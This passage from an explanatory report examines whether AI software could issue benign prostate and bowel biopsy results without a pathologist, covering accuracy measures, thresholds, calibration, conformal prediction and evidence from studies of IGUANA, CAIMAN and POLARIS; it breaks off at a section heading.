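# AI-only reporting of benign biopsies: efficiency, safety and acceptability to patients and clinicians

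## Benign biopsies and the proposal to report them without a pathologist

A biopsy is a small sample of tissue taken for a pathologist, a doctor who diagnoses disease from tissue, to examine under magnification. Many biopsies contain no cancer and some contain no disease at all, but a pathologist has to read them to find that out. Software can now use whole-slide images, which are high-resolution digital scans of stained tissue on glass slides, to separate biopsies that look benign or normal from those that do not. One proposal is to let the software issue the benign and normal results itself, so that pathologists have more time for other work. An AI-only report is a result issued this way, without a pathologist looking at the slide.

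Reporting benign biopsies without a pathologist is attractive where pathologists are scarce. The danger is that if the software misses a disease, the patient will be told there is none, and nobody in the laboratory will have looked at the slide.

### From needle to signed report

Prostate biopsy is a convenient example because much of the British evidence concerns it. *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis* (2026) describes the route through an English hospital. It is the scope for an appraisal of eight AI products by the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service (NHS) on what is worth paying for. A man with a raised blood level of prostate specific antigen (PSA) has an MRI scan, and if it looks suspicious, his doctors offer a biopsy. The standard method samples six to eight sites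 with a needle under local anaesthetic. A more thorough version under general anaesthetic can take over 50 cores, each a thin thread of tissue.

The cores go straight into formalin, a preservative. Laboratory staff log them, embed them in paraffin wax, cut very thin sections and mount these on glass. They stain the sections with haematoxylin and eosin, the standard pair of dyes, to make the cells visible. Prostate cores tend to curl and break, so preparing them needs care. In a digital laboratory, a scanner turns each slide into a whole-slide image, which a consultant pathologist reads on a screen.

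Articulate Pro, a study of AI assistance at three specialist NHS centres, followed 1,613 cases with roughly 14,000 slides, or about nine per case (Browning, Colling and colleagues, 2026, *An evaluation of artificial intelligence assisted prostate biopsy reporting*). When the pathologist finds cancer, the report has to give its grade (the Gleason score, a measure of how aggressive it looks), its length in the core and several other features. A benign report is shorter, but the pathologist still has to look at all the tissue on every slide to rule out cancer, because one small focus is enough to establish it.

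If a slide leaves doubt, the pathologist can ask for deeper sections from the same wax block, show the case to a colleague, or order immunohistochemistry, which uses antibodies to stain particular proteins. Before the three centres started using AI, pathologists ordered immunohistochemistry in between 26% and 40% of cases. At the one centre with usable records of second opinions, they sought at least one in 8% of cases. Once satisfied, the pathologist authorises the report on the laboratory's computer system, a step that AI-only reporting would remove.

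### Benign and normal

A benign biopsy shows no cancer but may show other disease, whereas a normal biopsy shows no disease. A prostate core, for example, can show inflammation or atrophy and still be benign. A bowel biopsy can be free of cancer but show colitis that needs treatment. A report that said only "no cancer" would be accurate but would leave that patient untreated.

The biopsies that an AI program could reasonably report alone therefore depend on what its developers built it to find. To enter the NICE appraisal, a product must detect, grade and measure prostate cancer; recognising anything else is optional. One product, Ibex Prostate, also detects inflammation, atrophy and high-grade PIN (prostatic intraepithelial neoplasia, abnormal cells that line the glands without invading beyond them). If a program looks only for cancer and finds none, that supports reporting the biopsy as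 benign but not as normal. The distinction may matter little for prostate biopsies, because the urologist took them to look for cancer. But doctors often take bowel biopsies to look for inflammation, which rules out using a cancer-only program to report them.

Even the distinction between benign and malignant is not always clear. Atypical small acinar proliferation (ASAP) is a prostate finding that is suspicious but not sufficient for a cancer diagnosis. Browning and colleagues grouped PIN with the benign cases and ASAP with the cancers, which is defensible, but they also noted that ASAP lacks clear criteria and that pathologists often disagree about it. It made up 2.9% to 9.2% of cases in their study, depending on the hospital and the phase. When a second look changed one man's result from benign to ASAP, he stayed on PSA monitoring, but with a lower threshold for another biopsy if his PSA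 rose. Whether a program makes a serious error by calling such a biopsy benign is a matter of judgement, and the published accuracy figures change considerably depending on that judgement.

### Four arrangements that share a name

People use "triage" and "assistance" for at least four different ways of working, and only one of them takes the pathologist away.

The mildest option is to have the software score new slides and move the suspicious ones to the top of the queue. A pathologist still reads every slide, but the benign cases wait a little longer.

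In a second read, the pathologist sees the AI output after reaching a diagnosis. In Articulate Pro, pathologists completed each case without AI, including any extra stains and opinions, and locked their report before opening the software's output. A colleague then adjudicated defined types of disagreement. The diagnosis or grade changed in 21 of 386 cases (5.4%), and in five cases (1.3% of the 386) the change could have affected the patient's management. A second read can catch a pathologist's errors, but it adds work. One of the three centres gave up on the full protocol after 11 cases because the data entry and compulsory adjudication took too long.

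In a concurrent read, the pathologist can consult the AI output at any time, which makes time savings possible. When the three centres moved from no AI to concurrent reading, all of them requested less immunohistochemistry. Average time from the laboratory's receipt of the case to the signed report fell by 30 hours at one centre, with no statistically significant change at the other two. Concurrent reading also risks automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it adequately. Browning and colleagues warned that over-reliance could lead pathologists to miss cancers and ASAP, and suggested that pathologists continue to examine all the tissue on the slide. That precaution protects patients but limits the time saved on benign slides while a pathologist remains responsible for them.

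AI-only reporting goes further and removes the human reading. The same program and score could serve in any of these arrangements, which differ in whether anyone looks at a slide with a low score.

Some laboratories already use AI routinely under pathologist supervision. NICE says laboratories use the products for triage, first read or second read, and lists five of the eight as already in NHS use. At least two of the three Articulate Pro centres have adopted AI-assisted prostate diagnosis for the long term. The NICE scope rules out AI-only reports for all eight products, which "should not be used for final decision-making without pathologist oversight", and AI-only reporting of prostate biopsies remains a proposal in the NHS. All of these uses require scanned slides. About 80% of acute and specialist hospital trusts (the bodies that run NHS hospitals) make some primary diagnoses from digital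 images, but only about 51 trusts report more than half their cases that way.

### How to count the errors

Suppose a laboratory runs 1,000 biopsies through a program and then has pathologists establish the truth about each. The counts here are invented.

| | Truly abnormal | Truly benign or normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software flags as abnormal | 190 | 240 | 430 |
| Software calls benign or normal | 10 | 560 | 570 |
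| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Prevalence is the share of biopsies that are truly abnormal, here 200 of 1,000, or 20%. Sensitivity is the share of truly abnormal biopsies that the software flags, here 190 of 200, or 95%. Specificity is the share of truly benign or normal biopsies that the software classifies as benign or normal, here 560 of 800, or 70%. The negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of AI-negative biopsies (the 570 in the second row) that are truly benign or normal, here 560 of 570, or 98.2%.

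The second row is the important one for AI-only reporting. Its total is the number of biopsies a pathologist might not have to read, and the 10 are patients whose abnormality was missed. The 240 false alarms take up time but do no other harm under this scheme, since a pathologist reads those biopsies anyway.

The software gives each biopsy a score and treats those scoring below a threshold as benign or normal. Lowering the threshold reduces both the number of abnormal biopsies missed and the number of benign ones cleared. For example, the software might miss 2 abnormal biopsies instead of 10, but clear 300 benign ones instead of 560. Sensitivity would rise to 99% and NPV to 99.3%, while the number of biopsies that could skip the pathologist would fall from 570 to 302. Safety and time saved therefore depend on the same threshold, and a developer who quotes the best figure for each from different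 thresholds is claiming a combination the software cannot achieve.

NPV also changes with prevalence, even when the software stays the same. If sensitivity stays at 95% and specificity at 70%, but 800 of the 1,000 biopsies are abnormal, the program misses 40 and correctly clears 140, so NPV drops to 78%. If only 1% of biopsies were abnormal, a program that called every biopsy benign would have an NPV of 99% and a sensitivity of zero. A high NPV from a clinic where disease is rare is therefore weak evidence of how the program would perform in a clinic where disease is common.

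Abnormal results are common in prostate biopsy clinics. Before AI, 77% of cases at the three Articulate Pro centres were cancer or ASAP. During the second-read phase at the largest centre, the software flagged 204 of 211 abnormal cases, a sensitivity of 96.7%. However, 7 of its 30 AI-negative cases were abnormal, all of them ASAP, giving an NPV of 77%. In the concurrent-read phase at the same centre, 2 of 62 AI-negative cases were abnormal, giving an NPV of 97%. Between the two phases, the share of cases that pathologists labelled ASAP fell from 9.2% to 3.9%. Browning and colleagues suspected that pathologists in the earlier phase may have been over-thinking cases before they saw the AI output. The numbers of AI-negative cases are small, and in both phases the software was judged against the final diagnosis of a pathologist who had access to its output, which could make the software look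 more accurate than it is.

Error rates also depend on whether errors are counted by slide or by case. If a program misses cancer on one slide but catches it on another from the same man, it has made an error on the slide but not on the case. In *Artificial Intelligence technologies to assist histopathology for prostate cancer diagnosis*, the protocol for NICE's evidence review, Brazzelli and Boyers (2026) plan to analyse patient-level and slide-level results separately for this sort of reason.

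### Too few pathologists, more biopsies

The case for AI-only reports starts from a shortage of pathologists. NICE relies on the Royal College of Pathologists' *Workforce census*, run in early 2025, which found that 47% of pathologists were 50 or older and that 60% of UK consultants worked beyond their contracted hours in a typical week. In the first results, released that June, 78% of respondents thought staffing inadequate for long-term stability and growing demand (Royal College of Pathologists, 2025). More than 2,900 members answered, a response rate of 31% (Royal College of Pathologists, 2026). They came from all 17 pathology specialties, including blood sciences and microbiology, so these figures describe the profession as a whole and only indirectly the people who read biopsies.

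In histopathology, the branch of pathology that diagnoses disease from tissue, 29% of consultants are over 55 and 19% are likely to retire within five years, according to 2021 to 2024 data in the Royal College of Pathologists' *The pathology workforce*. The vacancy rate is less certain, because the 12% figure still cited dates from 2018, according to the College's evidence for the government's ten-year workforce plan (Royal College of Pathologists, 2025).

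*Review 2026* (2026), a study of UK pathology commissioned by the Institute of Biomedical Science (IBMS), the professional body for laboratory scientists, gives newer figures. Vacant consultant posts across pathology in England rose from 142 to 209 full-time equivalents between 2023–24 and 2024–25, and 84% of trusts had at least one. As much as 30% of histopathology work may now go to outside providers. The share of trusts meeting the ten-day target for histopathology fell from 14% in 2020 to 2% in the first seven months of 2025. Many more trusts were submitting data by 2025, which may explain some of the fall, but 2% is still very low. The government wants 98% of histopathology tests reported within ten days by March 2029, which the Royal College of Pathologists called "ambitious" given consultant staffing.

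Demand is harder to measure because no national dataset records pathology workload. The College estimates growth of about 10% a year across all of pathology. For histopathology alone, *Accelerating towards digital*, a trade article in Pathology in Practice that draws on the company LDPath, puts growth at about 4.5% a year. At 10% the work doubles in a little over seven years, and at 4.5% in about sixteen.

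A shortage of pathologists does not by itself justify AI-only reporting, because it could also be eased by training more pathologists and giving more reporting to laboratory scientists. In 2025 there were 985 applications for 104 histopathology training posts across the UK, so the immediate limit is the number of funded posts and people to teach in them, although a new medical graduate needs eight to ten years to qualify as a pathologist. Laboratory scientists can take on defined areas of reporting. IBMS counts 42 who have completed the joint histopathology programme and around 60 in training, and complains that some hospitals do not let them use their qualifications. Using scientists also moves high-volume, simpler work away from consultants, but a trained person still examines each biopsy.

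The government is also paying for technology. In *Cancer*, a written answer to Parliament, the health minister Ashley Dalton (2026) listed £604 million for digital diagnostics, including digital pathology, and £96 million for automating histopathology. In a companion submission on productivity, the Royal College of Pathologists (2025) expected automation and AI to offset the workforce gap only partly. It also relayed a concern directly relevant to benign biopsies, that trainees learn what normal tissue looks like from the straightforward cases a machine would take.

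### Two questions

A shortage of pathologists explains why a laboratory might want AI-only reports, but whether it should issue them depends on whether they are safe and useful enough and whether the people affected accept them. Judging safety and usefulness requires knowing how often biopsies that the AI reports as negative contain disease, how this compares with pathologists' own misses, and how many hours the laboratory saves. The people affected are the patients who receive the result, the clinicians who act on it and the pathologists whose department issues it. They might not accept even accurate reports. NICE cites work by the Academy of Medical Sciences suggesting that patients strongly support AI in healthcare if it improves quality and frees up time, but this support may not extend to a result that no pathologist has checked.

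The outcomes in NICE's appraisal include accuracy, reporting time and acceptability, but the appraisal does not cover AI-only reporting. Brazzelli and Boyers will compare pathologists who use AI with pathologists who do not.

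## How the software decides which biopsies no pathologist sees

The safety of AI-only reporting depends partly on which biopsies the software may report. The most detailed British design is COBIx (Colon and Rectal Endoscopic Biopsy), a program that separates normal large bowel biopsies from abnormal ones. Its developers want it to report the normal ones on its own. In 2019, 34.5% of large bowel biopsies at seven British sites were normal, according to the validation study's protocol, University Hospitals Coventry and Warwickshire NHS Trust's *COBIx* (2025).

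*The case for delegated AI autonomy for Human AI teaming in healthcare* (Jia, Evans and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for when a program should report alone, and uses COBIx as its example. Three of its eight authors have ties to Histofy, which owns the algorithm, according to the University of Warwick's project page, *COBIx*. David Snead is a co-founder, shareholder and director, Simon Graham is a co-founder and shareholder, and Harriet Evans works occasional sessions there. Snead is also chief investigator of the validation study, which enrolled 10,594 cases. Its registry entry, ISRCTN's *COBIx* (2024), listed no results when it was last edited in June 2026. This section therefore describes a design, and most of the description comes from people with an interest in it.

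### From scanned slide to score

Before COBIx analyses a slide, an automated check looks for blur, folded tissue, staining faults and too little tissue. If an image fails, the hospital rescans or replaces it in the validation study, while in the clinical design the slide goes to a pathologist. COBIx also has to exclude tissue it was not built for, such as the lining of the small bowel or the anus, which sometimes appears in the same biopsies because both adjoin the large bowel.

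The program then outlines the structures a pathologist would examine: the glands, the hollow centre (lumen) of each gland, and the nuclei of different cell types. Healthy large bowel has evenly spaced, tube-shaped glands, and many diseases distort them or fill the tissue around them with inflammatory cells. A neural network converts measurements of these features into a classification.

Published accounts differ on how COBIx works. Jia and colleagues refer readers to *Screening of normal endoscopic large bowel biopsies with interpretable graph learning* (Graham, Minhas and colleagues, 2023), which describes a program called IGUANA. IGUANA takes 25 measurements of each gland, links neighbouring glands into a network, and combines the results into one score for the slide. The protocol instead describes COBIx as a combination of two other programs, HoVer-Net and IDaRS. HoVer-Net identifies individual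 cells, while IDaRS learns from slides labelled only with an overall diagnosis by picking out the most informative patches. An earlier version that used IDaRS alone detected tumours and polyps very well but was weaker on inflammation, so the developers added cell recognition. Because the accounts differ, IGUANA's errors are only a rough guide to COBIx's.

COBIx puts each specimen into one of five classes:

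| Class | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Normal | Healthy tissue, or slight changes of no significance |
| Neoplastic, urgent | Cancer, high-grade dysplasia (severely abnormal cells that have not invaded), lymphoma and some other tumours |
| Neoplastic, non-urgent | Other growths, such as low-grade polyps |
| Non-neoplastic, urgent | Active inflammation, ulceration, dead tissue, or damage from poor blood supply |
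| Non-neoplastic, non-urgent | Any other abnormality |

Slides in all four abnormal classes go to a pathologist, with the urgent classes first. The software should classify a whole slide as abnormal even if it contains only a small area of cancer or high-grade dysplasia.

A biopsy gets an AI-only report only if the software classifies it as normal and its score passes a threshold. A threshold that misses fewer abnormal slides also clears fewer normal ones. In Graham and colleagues' internal testing, raising IGUANA's sensitivity from 97% to 99% cut the share of normal slides it could clear from 79% to 54%. If COBIx cleared a specimen, the hospital's system would add an automated report to the patient's record and might also send it to the patient through the NHS App. A pathologist would look at the slide only if the clinician asked or the laboratory picked it for a quality check.

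The protocol classifies each specimen separately, with about three expected per patient. A laboratory would therefore have to decide whether to send all of a patient's specimens to a pathologist when one is abnormal. Doing so would save less time, but the pathologist would see the whole case.

### Three routes and six criteria

Jia and colleagues would send each case down one of three routes. On the AI-only route, the software's result is final. On the clinician-only route, the software makes no prediction. On the combined route, the clinician sees the software's prediction and makes the final decision.

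Some earlier schemes relied mainly on the software's confidence to decide how to handle each case. One of them, CoDoc, accepts the AI's answer when the AI is confident and otherwise leaves the decision to a clinician. Jia and colleagues object that a confident answer can still be too important to leave unchecked. Another scheme automates only the chest X-rays that the AI confidently calls normal. This is safer, but it makes no use of the AI's findings on abnormal X-rays. A breast screening scheme adds a warning when the radiologist passes over something the AI confidently considers a lesion. Jia and colleagues regard it as the closest to their own, but say it too leaves out the patient's clinical context.

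Their delegation criteria, the rules that choose the route, draw on six factors:

| Factor | Question for the designers | Answer for COBIx |
|---|---|---|
| Type of task | Which inputs, outputs and patients can the software handle? | Standard-stained large bowel biopsies from adults |
| Clinical context | What does the clinician know that the software does not? | Endoscopy findings, transplant history, suspected diseases |
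| Criticality of the decision | How much would each output affect the patient? | A pathologist sees every abnormal result |
| Confidence score | Does a higher score really mean fewer errors? | Only confident normal results can skip the pathologist |
| Failure modes of AI | Which diseases does the software tend to miss? | Suspicion of such a disease sends the case to a pathologist |
| Failure modes of humans | Where do clinicians tend to make mistakes? | Not used at present |

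The designers first consider the type of task, because it determines whether delegation is suitable at all. Jia and colleagues think delegation suits image-based work such as pathology better than intensive care, where a patient's condition can change quickly. The designers then weigh the other five factors together, and they have to review the rules whenever the software changes.

The last row is empty because pathologists' difficulties with these biopsies are varied and poorly defined, and COBIx may share them. Criticality is also more complicated than the table shows. A correct normal result matters little because the patient needs no treatment, but a wrong one can leave a cancer or colitis untreated. Jia and colleagues recognise this risk, and their main safeguard is comparing the slide with the endoscopy.

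### Four patients

If COBIx confidently classifies a patient's slide as normal and the endoscopist also saw a normal bowel, the case takes the AI-only route. The endoscopist has looked at the bowel's inner surface and the software has analysed the tissue, so two different kinds of evidence agree.

Agreement between the endoscopy and the software is weaker evidence against diseases that both tend to miss. In collagenous and lymphocytic colitis, together known as microscopic colitis, the bowel usually looks normal through the endoscope and only the biopsy shows the disease. IGUANA also had difficulty detecting these conditions. The endoscopy check therefore gives little protection against missing microscopic colitis, which is one of the main reasons for taking biopsies from a bowel that looks normal. A laboratory could close much of this gap by sending biopsies from every patient with chronic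 watery diarrhoea to a pathologist, but this would leave fewer for the software to report.

If the slide and score are the same but the endoscopist saw an inflamed or ulcerated area, the slide goes to a pathologist, because one of the two findings may be wrong or the small sample may have missed the diseased area. The pathologist can order deeper sections or ask for another biopsy. It might be better here for the pathologist to read the slide before seeing the AI output rather than alongside it, since Jia and colleagues warn that the output can anchor clinicians.

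The third patient has had a stem cell transplant and may have graft-versus-host disease, in which immune cells from the donor attack the patient's own tissues. Jia and colleagues cite this as an example of a disease too rare for COBIx to have learned to detect. The case takes the clinician-only route, even if COBIx confidently scores it as normal. This safeguard depends on the laboratory knowing about the transplant. If the request form mentions only diarrhoea, the case could look just like the first patient's. The hospitals in the validation study searched their archives for graft-versus-host disease and dozens of other rare conditions, so the study's results may show how COBIx handles them.

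The scan of the fourth patient's slide is blurred. The quality check stops it before COBIx classifies it, and the case goes to a pathologist, who can ask for a new scan or look at the glass slide under a microscope. Without this check, the software might still score an image too poor to give a reliable result.

### What a confidence score means

A score is calibrated if it matches how often the software is right. Of 1,000 slides that a calibrated program scores at 0.9 for normal, about 900 are normal and 100 are abnormal. A threshold of 0.9 would be too low for AI-only reports, because slides scoring just above it would have almost a one in ten chance of showing disease. At a score of 0.99, about 10 in 1,000 would be abnormal. But if the program were overconfident and only 95% of the slides it scored at 0.99 were normal, about 50 in 1,000 would be abnormal.

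Neural networks are often overconfident, partly because of how developers train them. The network produces a raw number for each class, and a formula called softmax converts these into probabilities that add up to one. For example, raw numbers of 4 for normal and 0 for abnormal become a 98.2% probability of normal. Increasing the 4 to 8 raises the probability to 99.97% without changing the classification. Training penalises the network whenever it gives the correct answer a probability below 100%. Once the network classifies nearly all its training slides correctly, further training can still reduce the penalty by making the raw numbers larger. The network's confidence then rises even if it is no more accurate on new slides.

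Inflated scores can still be useful because, as Jia and colleagues note, correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones. Developers can therefore choose a threshold by counting the errors above each possible one on test slides. They can also recalibrate the scores against slides with known diagnoses. Graham and colleagues reported that IGUANA's scores were well calibrated.

Scores that are well calibrated at one hospital may not be at another. The share of large bowel biopsies that were normal ranged from 27% in Glasgow to 50.7% in Oxford, according to the COBIx protocol. Suppose that at a hospital where half the biopsies are normal, 90% of those scoring 0.9 are normal. At a hospital where only 27% are normal, that figure would fall to about 77%, assuming normal slides look the same at both hospitals and so do abnormal ones.

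### Why unfamiliar tissue can score as normal

A program with only normal and abnormal classes has to divide its probability between them, even if its training data did not include the disease on the slide. It will not necessarily classify such a slide as abnormal. If the disease does not change the features that the program measures, the program may well give the slide a high probability of being normal.

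In *Evaluating the pathological and clinical implications of errors* (Evans, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), pathologists reviewed 218 slides that IGUANA had called normal, contrary to the original diagnosis. Eighteen contained granulomas, small clusters of immune cells that can be a sign of Crohn's disease or infection. IGUANA had not been trained to recognise them, and in one case it mistook some of the immune cells for ordinary connective tissue. Three slides showed spirochaetosis, in which bacteria coat the surface of the bowel but cause little other change. IGUANA did not measure surface abnormalities.

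IGUANA also missed diseases that it should have been able to recognise. On one slide, it correctly marked a small precancerous area as abnormal, but the combined score was normal because the rest of the tissue was healthy. On another, it left a fragment of abnormal tissue out of its analysis because the fragment was so small. COBIx addresses the first problem for the most dangerous findings by treating a slide as abnormal if even a small area shows cancer or high-grade dysplasia, but this rule cannot help with tissue that the program never analyses. The pathologists rated only 6 of the 218 slides as poor quality, so a better blur check would have prevented few of these errors.

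### Letting the software abstain

For AI-only reporting, it is useful if the software can refer uncertain slides to a pathologist. The simplest method is to refer any slide for which the confidence score falls below a threshold. Developers can also train several networks and refer slides on which their outputs differ, or use Bayesian methods, which estimate uncertainty within the model itself. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites earlier comparisons in which these two approaches did not consistently outperform the confidence score of a single network.

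Conformal prediction is a way of abstaining with a mathematical guarantee. The software gives a set of plausible answers instead of a single one. For a biopsy, the set might contain "normal", "abnormal" or both. A slide with both goes to a pathologist, as does the occasional slide with an empty set. *Implementing Trust in Non-Small Cell Lung Cancer Diagnosis* (2025) describes the usual steps, which a small invented example can illustrate.

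A laboratory sets aside 99 slides that the developers did not use for training and whose true diagnoses it knows. For each slide, it subtracts the probability that the software gave to the true diagnosis from one, so a higher result means a worse fit. It ranks the 99 results from lowest to highest and, for a 90% guarantee, takes the 90th as the cut-off. If the cut-off is 0.7, the set of possible diagnoses for a new slide includes every one with a probability of at least 0.3. A slide with probabilities of 95% normal and 5% abnormal gets the single answer "normal", but one with 60% and 40% gets both answers and goes to a pathologist.

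If the new slide comes from the same source as the other 99, its result is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling in the first 90, in which case the set includes the true diagnosis. In symbols, P(true diagnosis is in the set) ≥ 1 − α, where α is the tolerated error rate, here 10%. This guarantee holds even if the software is inaccurate or overconfident, although poor software will give both answers more often.

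The guarantee applies to all slides taken together, but AI-only reporting depends on the slides that get the single answer "normal". Mehrtens and colleagues show that the error rate among those slides can be much higher than the overall rate. With 90% coverage, the software could give both answers for 90% of slides and a wrong single answer for the other 10%. The guarantee would hold, but every slide that skipped the pathologist would have the wrong result.

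One remedy is to calibrate on abnormal slides alone, which limits the share of abnormal biopsies that the software clears. This guarantees a minimum sensitivity, but the NPV would still depend on how common disease is. The guarantee also covers abnormal biopsies as a whole, so sensitivity could be lower for some diseases. Guaranteeing 99% sensitivity for collagenous colitis alone would require at least 99 calibration slides showing it. With fewer, the software could meet the guarantee only by never clearing a slide.

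Mehrtens and colleagues recommend another remedy, selective classification, in which the laboratory chooses a confidence threshold so that, with high probability, the slides above it reach a required accuracy. For example, a laboratory that had fixed its threshold in advance would need about 300 cleared test slides with no errors to be 95% sure that at least 99% of cleared biopsies are normal. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* presents a related method, StratCP, which limits the error rate among the patients for whom the software acts. Its developers tested it in eye disease and brain tumours, partly on standard-stained slides.

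Abstention can work well in practice. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues tested it on 794 prostate biopsies from the same laboratory and scanners as the training slides (*Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*, 2022). Without abstention, the software made 14 errors in detecting cancer. With conformal prediction, it made one and passed 175 biopsies (22%) to a human. It gave "benign" as the only answer for 316 biopsies, one of which contained cancer. On 179 biopsies chosen for their unusual tissue, errors fell from 44 to 3, but the software passed 80% of them to a human. Mehrtens and colleagues cite this study as a misuse of conformal prediction because it relies on the accuracy of single answers, which the method does not guarantee. Their objection is correct, but the error counts are still evidence about this program on these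 slides.

The guarantee also depends on calibration slides and new slides being exchangeable, meaning that they come from the same mix of patients, diseases, stains and scanners. When Olsson and colleagues used images from a scanner absent from the training data, errors exceeded the tolerated rate at every level they tested. Mehrtens and colleagues saw the same failure with lymph node images from new hospitals and when they changed only the proportion of images with cancer. Recalibrating on 1,000 images from the new hospitals restored the guarantee.

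A hospital adopting such a system would therefore need its own calibration slides, and new ones whenever its scanner, staining or mix of patients changed. It might notice the problem early, since Olsson and colleagues could detect a systematic difference with 49 slides when only the scanner had changed, and with 10 to 12 when the laboratory had changed too.

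## Evidence from bowel and other gut biopsies

Several research teams have tested software that separates normal bowel biopsies from abnormal ones, and some intend it to report the normal ones without a pathologist. Their studies are the closest available evidence on how often AI-only reports would be wrong. Pathologists also diagnosed every biopsy, so no patient received an AI-only report and the error rates are estimates.

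### The 2023 studies of large bowel slides

Graham and colleagues tested IGUANA on 6,591 slides from 3,291 patients. They divided the 5,054 slides from Coventry into three parts, trained the program on two parts and tested it on the third, then rotated the parts until they had tested it on every slide. The remaining 1,537 slides came from two other English hospital trusts and a laboratory in Portugal.

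The area under the curve (AUC), a common summary of accuracy, is the probability that a program gives a randomly chosen abnormal slide a higher abnormality score than a randomly chosen normal one. IGUANA's AUC was 0.98 in Coventry and averaged 0.97 at the other sites. These figures are high, but they summarise performance across all thresholds, and AI-only reporting would use only the most cautious ones. At 99% sensitivity, IGUANA cleared an average of 55% of the normal slides from the other sites, almost the same share as in Coventry. Graham and colleagues thought 99% a reasonable target because pathologists also miss some disease and because British guidelines for breast biopsies use the same figure.

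Largely the same team developed a second program, CAIMAN, described in *Development and validation of artificial intelligence-based prescreening of large-bowel biopsies* (Bilal, Tsang and colleagues, 2023). They used the same Coventry slides and almost the same slides from elsewhere, so their results do not independently confirm Graham and colleagues'. They trained CAIMAN on the overall diagnosis of each slide, without anyone marking individual glands or cells. The program cuts each slide into small square tiles, scores each tile and averages the scores.

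At 99% sensitivity, both programs cleared far fewer slides at some sites than at others:

| Source of slides | Number of slides | Normal slides cleared by CAIMAN | All slides cleared by IGUANA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coventry | 5,054 | 56% | 32% |
| South Warwickshire | 257 | 45% | 31% |
| East Suffolk and North Essex | 148 | 26% | 17% |
| Portugal | about 1,130 | 56% | 13% |

The figures in the last column are lower because they include abnormal slides too. Only about a fifth of the Portuguese slides were normal, so even a perfect program could have cleared no more than that.

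The 99% sensitivity is also less certain than it looks, because the researchers already knew the diagnoses and set the threshold for each set of slides so that the program caught 99% of the abnormal ones. A hospital would have to choose its threshold in advance, and sensitivity on its own slides might then be 97% or 99.5%. The smallest set had about 90 abnormal slides, so missing just one would have taken sensitivity below 99%. The number of normal slides CAIMAN could clear in that set therefore depended largely on the single most normal-looking abnormal slide.

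Inflammation is harder for these programs to detect than cancer. CAIMAN cleared 84% of normal slides at 99% sensitivity when Bilal and colleagues compared them only with neoplastic slides (polyps and cancers), but 48% when they compared them only with the other abnormal slides, mostly inflammation. IGUANA also detected inflammation poorly, missing 29% of slides with lymphocytic colitis and 46% of those with collagenous colitis. (Graham and colleagues call these false positive rates, but the figures describe missed slides.)

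### Missed slides and mistaken diagnoses

At 99% sensitivity, CAIMAN missed 22 of the 2,294 abnormal slides from Coventry. Six of the 22 were neoplastic, including one that showed cancer. CAIMAN had detected the abnormal area on that slide, but the area covered only two tiles, and averaging them with the normal tiles produced a low score.

Three pathologists then re-examined the 22 slides and decided that 3 of the 6 neoplastic slides and 13 of the 16 others were normal after all, which leaves only 6 real misses. The original pathologists had also missed disease. Of eight supposedly normal slides that CAIMAN scored as highly abnormal, six turned out to be abnormal. Graham and colleagues also checked the six "normal" slides with IGUANA's highest abnormality scores, and all six showed inflammation or a polyp.

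These reviews show that routine diagnoses contain errors, which makes it hard to measure a sensitivity of 99% or more. They also bias the results in the software's favour, because reviewers who re-examine only the slides on which the software and the original pathologist disagreed can only turn disagreements into agreements. They will not find abnormal slides that both called normal. AI-only reporting would miss these slides too, so they matter for patients even though they are not counted as software errors.

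The choice of slides probably made the task easier too. Bilal and colleagues left out badly focused slides, small bowel tissue, and some slides with slight changes that they considered insignificant, including some cases of spirochaetosis. A hospital could screen out the blurred slides automatically, but it would not know in advance which slides had only slight changes.

### POLARIS and low-grade adenomas

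A newer program, POLARIS, had a stricter test. Julbø, Henriksen and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Reliable classification of polyps based on artificial intelligence*. They developed it on 15,079 slides from 2,993 patients in the British bowel cancer screening programme. They built it on H-optimus-0, an openly available foundation model, which is a large network already trained on many images. Before testing POLARIS, they wrote down which version they would test and how. They then tested it on 10,842 slide images from another hospital, Cheltenham General Hospital, made on two types of scanner.

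POLARIS sorts slides into five classes of increasing cancer risk, which Julbø and colleagues combine into two categories. The category "not requiring pathological review" contains normal tissue and tubular adenomas with low-grade dysplasia. These adenomas are common polyps with mildly abnormal cells, and a small proportion eventually become cancer. All other polyps go in the category that a pathologist should review.

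In the Cheltenham test, POLARIS sent 98.9% of polyps with high-grade dysplasia or cancer for review (95% confidence interval 96.9% to 99.8%), which corresponds to about 3 misses in 283. It had caught all such polyps in the set used to tune it, so sensitivity fell slightly at the new hospital, as one might expect. POLARIS also placed 83% of the normal slides and low-grade tubular adenomas in the no-review category.

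The program did less well on the remaining polyps. Julbø and colleagues report a balanced accuracy of 86.65%, which is the average of its success rates on slides that needed review and slides that did not. It correctly classified 83.04% of the slides that did not need review, so it must have correctly classified about 90% of those that did. About one in ten polyps that needed a pathologist's review would therefore have missed it, although very few of these had high-grade dysplasia or cancer.

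POLARIS classified 97.9% of cases the same way when only the scanner changed.

Julbø and colleagues also handled disagreements more carefully than the 2023 studies. Three experienced pathologists examined the cases in which POLARIS differed most from the original diagnosis, first separately and then together. They did not see the program's answer, so they could not defer to it. They agreed with POLARIS rather than the original diagnosis in 92.5% of these cases. But these were the most extreme disagreements, where an error in the records is especially likely, so the figure does not show that POLARIS is usually right when it disagrees with a pathologist.

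Comparing POLARIS's 83% with IGUANA's 55% would be misleading. Clearing a low-grade adenoma counts as an error for IGUANA, but POLARIS is supposed to put it in the no-review category. The patients also differ, since POLARIS's developers trained it on slides from a screening programme, where doctors mainly look for polyps and cancer, while an ordinary hospital also takes many biopsies to look for colitis.

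A laboratory also could not turn the no-review category directly into normal reports. Low-grade adenomas are benign in that they are not cancer, but a patient who has had one may need their next colonoscopy sooner. An AI-only report would therefore have to state whether there was an adenoma, and POLARIS's 83% does not show how well it can distinguish adenomas from normal tissue.

### Triage in NHS laboratories

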